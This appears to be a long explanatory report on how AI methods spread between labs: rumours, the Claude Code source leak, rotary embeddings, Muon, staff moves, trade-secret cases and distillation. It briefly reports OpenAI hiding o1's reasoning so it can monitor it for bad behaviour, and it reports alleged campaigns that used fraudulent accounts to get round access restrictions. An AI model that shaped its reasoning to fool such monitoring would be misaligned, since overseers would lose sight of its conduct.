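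DeepSeek used a tree search similar to the one behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A chess player usually has a few dozen legal moves, but a language model chooses each token from more than 100,000 options. Even if it considers only five continuations at each of ten steps, there are 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, possible solutions. DeepSeek limited how far the search could branch, but the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on a second model to judge unfinished answers, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a good one.

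These failures show how a plausible rumour could mislead followers, but not that one did. DeepSeek had its own reasons to try rewarding individual steps. In DeepSeekMath, published before o1, Shao and colleagues had found that this worked slightly better than rewarding only the final answer. The R1 paper does not give the cost of the failed attempts or explain what prompted them. It also shows only that a lab could match o1's results without search, not that o1 itself worked without it.

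### The source code of Claude Code

Anthropic's accident was a different kind of leak, because outsiders obtained the source code itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported on 31 March that the company had exposed about 500,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files. Anthropic appears to have uploaded all the original code to NPM, a platform where developers share software, instead of only the finished version that computers run. The company confirmed the leak the same day and blamed human error in packaging the release.

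The code was for the harness, the software around the model, and did not include Claude's weights. A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to carry out actions. When a programmer asks for a bug fix, the harness sends the request to the model with instructions and a list of available tools. If the model replies with a request to open a file, the harness opens it and sends back the contents. This repeats until the task is finished. The harness also restricts what the model may do. Some of Claude Code's abilities come from this software, so a rival could learn from it how to get more out of its own model, but not how to train a better one.

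A post on X drew attention to the leak, and by the afternoon of 31 March a security specialist had reviewed the code for Fortune. Anthropic could remove the files from NPM, as it had after a similar mistake in February 2025, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

Nolan describes only possible effects on rivals. A competitor might use the code to improve its own product, and developers might build open-source versions. The gain for the largest rivals was probably modest. OpenAI and Google had already published the code of their own command-line coding tools in 2025, so rivals had other working examples to study. Some of Anthropic's instructions may also suit Claude better than another company's model.

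A few days earlier, Anthropic had accidentally left almost 3,000 other files open to the public, including a draft blog post about a model called Mythos or Capybara. The draft described the model as larger, more capable and more expensive than Opus, the company's biggest model until then. Anthropic published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5 in June, so the name Mythos was genuine. Nolan thought the code leak was potentially more damaging than the draft leak. But a lab that already had a good harness might have cared more about the draft, because it suggested that Anthropic still thought building a bigger model was worthwhile.

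### Would rivals have tried the same ideas anyway?

An example shows how much money a rumour can save. Suppose a lab knows of four possible approaches, only one of them works, and a serious trial of each costs $5 million. If all four seem equally likely, the lab will pay for 2.5 trials on average, or $12.5 million, to find the one that works. If a rumour makes one approach 70 per cent likely and the other three 10 per cent each, the lab tries the favourite first, and the average falls to 1.6 trials, or $8 million. If the favourite is wrong, the lab needs three trials on average, or $15 million.

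The example assumes that every trial gives a clear answer. In practice, an approach may fail only because the team carried it out badly. A lab that believes a rumour may therefore keep paying for new attempts at an approach that will never work.

The savings also disappear if the lab would have tried the right approach first even without the rumour. This objection is strong for mixture-of-experts. Google, Meta and Chinese labs had all trained very large models of this kind by the end of 2021, so they already knew the method, and Hotz added only that OpenAI apparently relied on it for its best product. The SemiAnalysis report may have encouraged Mistral, which released Mixtral five months later, but Meta still chose a dense design for Llama 3 in 2024.

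The objection also partly holds for reasoning. DeepSeek published GRPO three months after the Q* report, but GRPO did not depend on anything in that report.

Rumours may matter more for how much a lab will spend on an idea it already knows. Suppose a training run costs $20 million and would be worth $100 million if it worked. The run makes sense only if the lab thinks the chance of success is above 20 per cent. A rumour that raises its estimate from 15 to 30 per cent can change the decision, even if the lab learns nothing technical from it. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens. Cottier asked researchers how much GPT-3 had sped up their labs' work, and similar interviews about the rumours of 2023 would help answer this.

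### How to grade a rumour

The first thing to check about a rumour is whether its source has seen the work or is guessing, for example from a project's name. The number of sources is a weaker guide. If GPT-4 did have 1.8 trillion parameters, the figure that Semafor attributed to eight people was too low by almost half. Several reports can also rely on the same people. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) repeated the Reuters story and its two sources, so it added no independent evidence that Q* existed.

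Specific claims are more useful to a rival and easier to check against what it can observe, but exact numbers can make a guess look like knowledge. OpenAI's prices and speed, for example, fitted a large mixture-of-experts model much better than a dense model of the same size, but a rival could not tell from them whether the model had eight experts or 16.

Confirmation is strongest when it comes from the company or from someone with independent access to the facts. One part of a rumour can turn out to be right while another remains doubtful, so each claim should be graded separately.

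| Claim | Source | How specific | Later evidence | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters | Hotz; Patel and Wong | Design and total size | Huang gave the same size; price and speed fit | Fairly high |
| GPT-4 has 16 experts and uses two at a time | Patel and Wong | Exact | No independent confirmation; Hotz said eight | Medium |
| OpenAI had made a breakthrough in reasoning | Tong and colleagues, from two unnamed people | Name and general results | o1 showed great progress ten months later | Fairly high |
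| OpenAI's reasoning method used tree search | Outsiders' guesses | General method | DeepSeek and Moonshot AI got similar results without it | Low |
| The leaked code belonged to Claude Code | The files themselves | Complete | Anthropic confirmed it | Very high |

A lab with spare compute can test a rumour in a small experiment, which is often easier than tracing its source. But a small experiment can understate an idea's value. DeepSeekMath reported only modest gains from GRPO, the algorithm later used to train R1.

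## What do blog posts, open code and job moves carry?

A blog post with working code can contain a whole recipe, and other researchers can find out within days whether it works, whereas a rumour gives them little to test. Two methods now common in large language models spread through posts and code. Rotary position embedding went from a Chinese blog to American labs, and the Muon optimiser went from an American coding contest to Chinese labs. Knowledge that isn't in the post or the code usually spreads only when a researcher changes jobs.

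### Rotary position embedding

Attention does not use word order, so a transformer needs extra information to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Vaswani and colleagues supplied it by adding numbers to each token to encode its position in the text. But the distance between two words usually matters more than their position. Some later methods encoded distance by altering the table of attention scores, so they could not be used with faster kinds of attention that never compute the table.

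On 23 March 2021, Su Jianlin (2021), in *Transformer Upgrade Path*, described a simpler way on his Chinese-language blog. He wrote down the property he wanted, that the score between two tokens should depend on their positions only through the distance between them, and worked backwards to a formula. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position:

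(Rₘq)ᵀ(Rₙk) = qᵀRₙ₋ₘk

Here q is the query of the token at position m, k is the key of the token at position n, and Rₘ is a rotation by m times a fixed angle. If that angle is 10 degrees, the arrows at positions 3 and 5 turn by 30 and 50 degrees, and those at positions 103 and 105 turn by 1,030 and 1,050 degrees. The difference is 20 degrees in both cases. In practice each pair of numbers turns at its own speed. The fastest turns 57 degrees per token. In a query of 128 numbers, the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens to turn a full circle.

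Su released code and a Chinese model with the post, but his evidence was weak. His model got 68.3 per cent right on a task comparing legal cases, against 68.1 for its predecessor. It reached 69.8 when it could read texts twice as long. He had found no other Chinese task suitable for testing long texts. He was also not an obvious person for American labs to follow. In his profile on the blog, Scientific Spaces, he jokes that he has not published a string of papers at the main AI conferences.

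The method reached English-speaking researchers four weeks later. On 20 April, EleutherAI, the volunteer group trying to replicate GPT-3, published *Rotary Embeddings* (2021), which explained the method in English and credited Su's posts. Su's own English preprint appeared the same day, according to interdb.jp's *Positional Encoding*. EleutherAI added better evidence from models with about 1.4 billion parameters. Their training progressed roughly 30 per cent faster than with the position method used in GPT-3, and 10 to 20 per cent faster than with the one in Google's T5. The rotations slowed each training step by only 1 to 3 per cent. The group also published short programs for PyTorch and JAX, another software library.

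EleutherAI used rotary embedding in GPT-NeoX-20B, and Google used it in PaLM, announced in April 2022, a little over a year after Su's post. Meta followed with LLaMA in February 2023. Google could have learned of the method from Su's preprint alone. In its paper, Meta credited Su with the invention but named GPTNeo, an EleutherAI model, as the inspiration for using it, so at least one large lab seems to have come to the method through EleutherAI.

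A later improvement began on Reddit, where a user showed in 2023 that rescaling the rotation angles lets a trained model handle longer texts than it saw in training. This led to YaRN, which stretches the slow rotations and leaves the fast ones almost unchanged. DeepSeek used YaRN for V3.

### Muon

An optimiser is the part of a training program that decides how to change the weights after each batch of text. For years most labs used AdamW, which sets the step size for each weight separately. In October 2024 Keller Jordan, an American researcher, introduced an alternative called Muon in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that it improved training speed by a factor of 1.35. Jordan released the code and explained the design in a blog post.

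The weights of a layer form a table, and so does each proposed change to them. Mathematically, such a change is a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength. Jordan noticed that a few strong directions usually dominate. Muon makes all of them about equally strong, which may help the network learn from rare but useful patterns, though he offered this explanation only as speculation. Calculating the strengths exactly would take too long, so Muon applies a formula to the whole table five times. Its effect on a direction of strength s is:

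s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

After five rounds, two directions that started with strengths of 1 and 0.01 both end up at about 0.70. The formula needs only matrix multiplications, and for typical language models it adds less than 1 per cent to the compute.

The contest made the claim unusually credible. Jordan complained that researchers had proposed many optimisers that they said beat AdamW but nobody adopted, and he mostly blamed comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In the contest, anyone who could tune AdamW well enough to beat Muon could take the record, but the next 12 records, set by seven researchers, all used Muon. The models were small, though, and Jordan did not know whether Muon would work with more than 20 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, or how to divide its calculations among thousands of chips.

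Moonshot AI gave a first answer on 24 February 2025, just over four months after Muon's first record. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, made two changes. The first was weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Without it, weights could grow too large for the 16-bit number format that labs use to save memory, as *AdaMuon* (2025) explains. The second change adjusts the size of the steps:

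W ← W − η(0.2 · √max(m, n) · O + λW)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, O is the change after Muon has evened out its directions, η is the learning rate, and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. The typical entry of O is smaller in a larger table, about 1/32 if the longer side has 1,024 entries and 1/64 if it has 4,096. Multiplying by 0.2 times the square root of the longer side brings both to about 0.2, close to AdamW's usual step. A lab can then keep the learning rate it tuned for AdamW. This also makes it easier to use the two together, which is necessary because AdamW still has to handle the parameters that do not form tables.

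Moonshot used this version to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. From its own measurements, Moonshot estimated that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW. This factor of 2 is well above the factor of about 1.3 that Jordan's group had found in training time. Moonshot released the model and its code for running Muon on many chips.

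Another problem appeared only in the much larger Kimi K2 of July 2025. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on the model, some attention scores grew out of control, and this happened more often with Muon, which Moonshot had borrowed, than with AdamW. One known fix caps the scores, but the queries and keys behind them can keep growing. Another rescales the queries and keys, but it does not work with multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design Moonshot had borrowed from DeepSeek, because the full keys are never computed when the model is in use.

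Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys whenever an attention score exceeds a limit. If the limit is 100 and the highest score is 400, halving both the query and the key brings the score down to 100. With QK-Clip, Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the prediction error.

Other Chinese labs have since adopted Muon. Zhipu AI used it for GLM-4.5 in July 2025, and DeepSeek used it for V4 in 2026. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used a scaling constant of 0.18, while Moonshot had used 0.2 for both Moonlight and K2. DeepSeek had evidently adopted Moonshot's version and retuned it. PyTorch now includes Muon in its standard library and lets users choose between Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's. The leading American labs rarely name their optimisers, so outsiders can't tell how many of them use Muon, but Jordan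 joined OpenAI soon after publishing his post.

Su also appears in Muon's history. Moonshot had hired him by then, which gave the company someone who could recognise a promising idea in a blog post before there was a paper about it. He co-wrote the February paper and explained in a blog post why Moonshot had chosen the optimiser.

### What a researcher knows that a paper omits

A paper on a new training method normally describes the version that worked. The people who built the method also remember which versions failed, at what size and with what first signs, and they know which published results their team could not reproduce. Moonshot's account of the failed remedies in K2 and DeepSeek's account of its failed tree search are unusual because they put some of this in writing. In the spring of 2025, an engineer from Moonshot could have warned a lab scaling up Muon about the runaway scores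 in one conversation. Without that warning, the lab would have had to discover them for itself, perhaps weeks into an expensive run.

The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar among physicists in the early 1970s. He studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and none succeeded using written sources alone. Every successful team had been in personal contact with people who already had a working one.

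A new employee's knowledge has limits, though. Large labs divide the work, so someone who knows the data pipeline well may know little about the reinforcement learning. Some of what people know also depends on their old employer's software and chips. Knowing which approaches failed can mislead too, since an approach that works poorly with a weak base model may succeed with a stronger one, as GRPO did.

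### Departures from Google DeepMind

The most detailed recent figures on job moves come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's analysis of 20,900 researchers and engineers at 10 companies, based on public information compiled in August 2026. The analysis excludes managers, interns and non-technical staff.

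| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Share of DeepMind's leavers it hired, past 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 12 in spring 2023; about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | – |
| Anthropic | 22 in 2025 | 25% |
| Meta | 3 in 2025 | 21% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 in 2025 | 14% |

Three direct rivals hired 60 per cent of the people who left DeepMind. Specialists in language models and systems that also handle images or sound made up 19.2 per cent of those leaving but 15.6 per cent of new arrivals. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind.

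The arrival ratios are a poor measure of how much knowledge leaves a lab, because they depend heavily on growth. Suppose two labs each lose 10 per cent of their staff in a year. If one doubles in size, it must hire 110 per cent of its original number, or 11 people for each one who left. If the other grows by 10 per cent, it must hire 20 per cent, or two for each one who left. Anthropic's technical staff has grown by about 152 per cent a year since 2022 and DeepMind's by 27 per cent, which accounts for at least part of the difference between their ratios. The table also compares DeepMind's latest quarter, which had not finished when Zeki collected the data, with full-year figures for the others. Public profiles miss some people, and they don't show what anyone worked on in secret.

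Some individual moves are easier to interpret. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Shazeer had worked on the transformer and mixture-of-experts, and had helped lead Google's Gemini models. He had left Google once before. In 2024, the company reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license his start-up's technology, in a deal that also brought him back (Kahn, 2026, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*).

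Neither man had publicly explained his decision when Kahn wrote about it. DeepMind staff whom Nolan interviewed mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and frustration with Google's position, and Zeki's researchers thought tighter publication rules might have contributed.

### Moves between American and Chinese labs

Yao Shunyu is the best-known researcher to have moved from a leading American lab to a Chinese company. He was first author on the paper that introduced tree-of-thoughts reasoning, which featured in guesses about Q*, and later worked at OpenAI on agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Tencent named him its chief AI scientist in December 2025 and put him in charge of its language models. Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, joined ByteDance earlier that year to lead basic research on AI. Both could bring experience of how a frontier lab chooses and tests ideas.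 How much of it they have used at Tencent and ByteDance is not public, and improvements in those companies' models would not prove that the ideas behind them came from OpenAI or Google.

Pay, by contrast, mostly favors American labs. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic but $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap is still roughly twofold after adjusting for purchasing power. The great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But politics can make an American employer less attractive. Another researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, citing Anthropic's hostile public statements about China as one reason.

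### Non-compete clauses and notice periods

California has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since 1872, and since 2024 the rule has also covered clauses signed in other states. A researcher can therefore leave OpenAI on Friday and start at a rival on Monday. Californian courts also reject the argument, which some other American courts have accepted, that an employer may block a move because the employee would inevitably use its secrets in the new job. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a court struck down the rule before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

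British law is stricter. Employers can enforce reasonable non-competes and put departing staff on garden leave, a notice period during which they are paid but do no work. Press reports in April 2025 described restrictions of up to a year for some of DeepMind's staff in Britain. Rivals followed o1 within months, so after a year away a researcher might return with a recipe that rivals already knew. General skill and the memory of failed approaches would lose less value.

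China also allows non-competes for managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. They can last up to two years after an employee leaves, if the employer pays compensation during that time. In law, at least, it is therefore easier to move from a Californian lab to a Chinese one than between two labs in Beijing.

### Trade-secret law

American trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. It is illegal to obtain such information by theft or by breaking a duty of confidentiality, but legal to work it out independently or by taking apart a lawfully bought product. Employees who change jobs can also keep using their general skill and experience. In principle, a training recipe that someone has memorised can be a trade secret, but the former employer would have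 to prove that the person disclosed or used it. Copying files is much easier to prove, because computers keep records of it.

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, while he was secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. He copied text into a notes program on his work laptop and converted it to PDF files, which hid its source. The material contained working details of Google's infrastructure, specifically its AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together, rather than a new training algorithm.

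xAI's case against Xuechen Li, one of its former engineers, rests on allegations. The company sued him in August 2025, claiming that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models to a personal device before leaving for a job at OpenAI. In September, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. The order was meant to prevent possible harm while the case continued, and was not a finding that Li had stolen anything. It does show that a Californian court will sometimes keep an engineer out of a particular job if there is evidence of copying, even though it would not enforce a non-compete.

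xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired away staff to obtain trade secrets. Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise it. She found that xAI had described the conduct of its former employees without alleging facts to show that OpenAI had encouraged them to take secrets or had used any. An employer therefore does not become liable merely by hiring people who are accused of taking files.

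## What can a rival learn from using a released model?

A company can learn from a rival's model by paying to use it, without hiring anyone or finding a leaked file. It can study how the model behaves and try to work out how the rival built it, or it can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them. Studying the model gives at best a rough idea of its design. Training on its answers can transfer much of its skill, but the company may learn nothing about how the rival produced that skill.

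### Clues in speed, price and token counts

A model's speed gives some idea of its size, because the chips have to read all the parameters in use for each token. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 tokens a second on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together can read about 27 terabytes a second. If the software reaches half that rate, the chips read about 134 gigabytes per token. At one byte per parameter, the model uses about 134 billion parameters for each token.

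This estimate depends on details that providers keep private. If the provider uses four chips and stores each parameter in two bytes, the estimate falls to 34 billion parameters. Some providers have a small model draft several tokens, which the large model checks in one pass. If each pass yields three tokens, the estimate for the original eight chips rises to about 400 billion. The same speed therefore fits models that differ in size by a factor of 12. Mixture-of-experts models complicate the estimate further, because chips that serve many users at once have to read every expert that any of those users needs.

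Comparing the speeds of two models is safer when they come from the same provider, since they probably run on similar chips and software. Epoch AI considers it plausible, based on speed, that OpenAI's mini models had several times fewer parameters than the larger models they learned from.

Price is a weaker clue because it includes the provider's profit. OpenAI charged 27 times as much for o1's output as DeepSeek charged for R1's, but a rival could not tell how much of the difference came from model size and how much from OpenAI's lack of competition when it set the price.

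OpenAI also bills customers for a reasoning model's hidden tokens and reports their number, so a rival can measure how much longer the model reasons about hard problems than easy ones. A rival may also be able to infer whether the model runs several chains of thought at once by comparing the count with the response time. If a model that normally writes 100 tokens a second spends two minutes on a problem, a single chain would produce about 12,000 tokens, so a count of 48,000 would suggest about four chains. A rival could have used this comparison to check the rumour that o1 relied on tree search, though a provider might leave discarded attempts out of the count.

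### Hidden and visible reasoning

The chain of thought is more useful to a rival than any of these numbers. It shows how the model checks its work and when it abandons an approach, and another lab can use the text directly as training data.

OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hide o1's reasoning, but it also gave other reasons, which Willison quotes in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, which works only if the model can write its thoughts freely. That meant the company could not train the model to keep its reasoning within company policy, and it did not want users to read the unfiltered text. It also mentioned user experience and competitive advantage. Willison took the last to mean that OpenAI did not want other models to learn from the reasoning, and as a developer he was unhappy with the decision.

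Anyone who runs R1's downloaded weights can see everything the model writes, including its reasoning, so DeepSeek could not have hidden it. R1's licence expressly allowed people to train other models on that text. DeepSeek had already shown the reasoning of R1-Lite-Preview, whose weights it did not release, and had advertised the visible reasoning as a feature.

The largest American labs now mostly show users summaries of their models' reasoning. Anthropic displayed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training. Google's Gemini models show summaries too. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) says that its users normally see final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the model's interactions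 with tools.

In that publication OpenAI also described an experiment testing how much a student model gains from seeing a stronger model's exact reasoning. It trained two copies of the same model on the stronger model's programming and defensive cybersecurity work. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw only the summaries and answers that users see. According to OKdiario's Spanish news report *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the copy that had seen the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it did better only at the highest level of compute tested, and the other copy did better at lower levels. OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning can still limit the transfer of hacking skills. But a rival could evidently learn a great deal from the summaries and answers alone, at least in the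 fields OpenAI tested.

### Two meanings of distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model. In the strict sense, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The training program reduces this quantity for each token:

L = −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's. Suppose a text begins "The weather today is", and the teacher gives "sunny" a probability of 0.6, "warm" 0.3 and "cold" 0.1. The student learns all three numbers from this one example.

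In the loose sense, the student is trained only on the words the teacher generated. If the teacher generated "sunny", the formula reduces to −log q("sunny"), and the student would need many samples of the same sentence to learn that "warm" was half as likely. A lab can get the full probabilities from its own model or an open-weight one, but customers of a closed model generally receive text and at most a few of the probabilities. When companies accuse a rival of distillation, they nearly always mean the loose kind.

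Many researchers use "distillation" loosely, for several ways of using one model (the teacher) to train another (the student). *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form as collecting the teacher's responses to a set of inputs and training the student on the resulting pairs. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that distillation can contribute to both pre-training and post-training. The teacher can also grade the student's answers, and the student's developer can use those grades as the reward for reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer.

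### How much compute does it save?

DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's output, and Epoch AI used the resulting models to estimate the value of distillation. The table shows the percentage each model got right.

| Model | Parameters used per token (billions) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
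| Qwen, 14B | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

*The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) reports that DeepSeek fine-tuned these models on about 800,000 written solutions, so Epoch AI seems to be mistaken in describing them as distilled in the strict sense. The difference matters because a rival could also fine-tune its own model on text from a closed model, if it could get the closed model's reasoning.

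The smallest student kept 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 47 per cent on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. The GPQA figure overstates what the student learned, because each question has four options and guessing alone would score 25 per cent on the test. The gap between MATH and GPQA is probably partly because a small model can learn a method for solving maths problems more easily than it can store many scientific facts. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by a factor of 100 or more on MATH.

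A rival that wants a general assistant needs a saving that holds across many subjects. Epoch AI found only two rough indications that distillation provides one. The first is that Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other methods, so distillation explains at most part of that gain. The second is that people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time in head-to-head comparisons, although OpenAI's mini models do clearly worse on some other tests.

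From this, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can save several times the compute but probably not ten times, which wouldn't be enough for many Chinese labs to close the gap with the American leaders. The evidence is weak. Distillation saved data for Olmo 3 and parameters for the mini models, and neither saving converts neatly into compute. OpenAI was also distilling its own models, so it had access to far more than a rival can buy.

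A rival needs only a modest amount of text. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples had around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion in all, roughly a thousandth of what a lab might use for pre-training.

### The accusations against Chinese labs

OpenAI first made this charge in January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, saying it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. During peer review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek denied that the model had copied OpenAI's reasoning. It acknowledged that the base model's training data included web pages with text written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added such text on purpose.

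The rebuttal is fairly convincing for R1's reasoning, since OpenAI did not show o1's raw reasoning and other groups got similar improvements using DeepSeek's published method. But it does not rule out that DeepSeek used OpenAI's answers elsewhere. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' output.

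The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In September, the company accused seven Chinese labs of further campaigns, including one by Alibaba that it called the largest it had measured.

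| Lab | Exchanges claimed in February 2026 | Exchanges claimed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu AI | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
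| SenseTime | – | No figure |

The campaigns Anthropic described in February differ too much in size to support the same conclusion. If an exchange has about 10,000 tokens, a figure that Epoch AI takes from Nathan Lambert, MiniMax obtained some 130 billion tokens, over 30 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. On the same assumption, DeepSeek obtained only 1.5 billion, less than half as many as it used for that distillation. Even if Anthropic is right about DeepSeek, that campaign could explain particular skills but hardly a whole model. Anthropic has since said that distillation produced significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gave no figures.

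Anthropic said it had identified the labs with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly moved almost half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

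Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. The company also has a stake in the argument, because it supports export controls. It argues that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends significantly on what they take from American models, and so does not show that the controls have failed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that Anthropic's figures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole, so the exchange counts alone cannot establish the company's claim. Still, the article describes a September advisory in which American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models.

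Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, called Anthropic's charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation. Three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

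Tian is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that it is legitimate. Labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard practice begins. The accusers therefore rely mainly on claims that rivals used fake accounts and broke terms of service.

Some outsiders look for evidence in the models' writing instead. They count which words and phrases a model uses unusually often and compare the results across models. Epoch AI mentions one such comparison that could suggest DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's output to training on Gemini's, but is unsure how much weight to give it. A model can also pick up another's habits from AI-written text on the web. Some people have even suggested that Anthropic trained on text from DeepSeek's models.

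American labs share information about these campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the techniques also have harmless uses, so a single request rarely reveals its purpose. A provider has to look for patterns across many accounts, and a campaign that uses several companies' models may be visible only when those companies share what they have seen.

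OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts in July 2026 to obtain its models' hidden reasoning and links a core group of the users to Moonshot. OpenAI shared its findings with the Forum. Tom's Hardware reports 16,000 suspicious requests from over 4,000 users during two days of heavy activity, but OpenAI did not disclose how many succeeded. In October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cautions that this report rests largely on anonymous sources and that no public technical evidence confirms it.

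### What the student's developer does not learn

A lab that trains on answers from a rival's model gets examples of what the rival's training produced. It does not learn which problems and rewards the rival used, which attempts failed, or how the rival kept thousands of chips working together. If the rival develops a new capability, the lab has to wait for the next release and collect answers again.

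Imitation also doesn't train a student to surpass its teacher. In the strict version, the training error is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. A lab can improve on this a little by training the student only on the teacher's correct answers. To go much further, it needs another source of feedback, such as reinforcement learning with checkable answers. DeepScaleR's developers did this on a small scale with a model distilled from R1, though the result still scored far below R1 on AIME. Epoch AI expects labs with little compute to need their own reinforcement learning as well, and cites Lambert's argument that broad reasoning ability typically requires it.

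Distillation can still be the better choice for a particular model. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, against 47 per cent when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to the same base model. But Alibaba later claimed that reinforcement learning had made its own model of that size perform as well as R1. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a 2026 conference paper, notes that findings conflict on which method improves reasoning more. The answer probably depends on the base model, the teacher and how much reinforcement learning the lab can run.

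Training on another model's answers can also make a model worse, as sometimes happened in the experiments in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities*. The researchers used labels in the instructions to distinguish two kinds of training example. The trained model's performance fell under one label but not under the other, so it had apparently learned bad habits tied to the first kind of example without losing its general ability.

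Distillation makes it hard to tell how far a method has spread, because a lab can train a student model that scores well without knowing the method behind the teacher. Suppose two labs each match a rival's new reasoning model after four months, one by building a working reinforcement learning system and the other by training on the rival's answers. Their release dates and scores are the same, but only the first lab could build the next model on its own.

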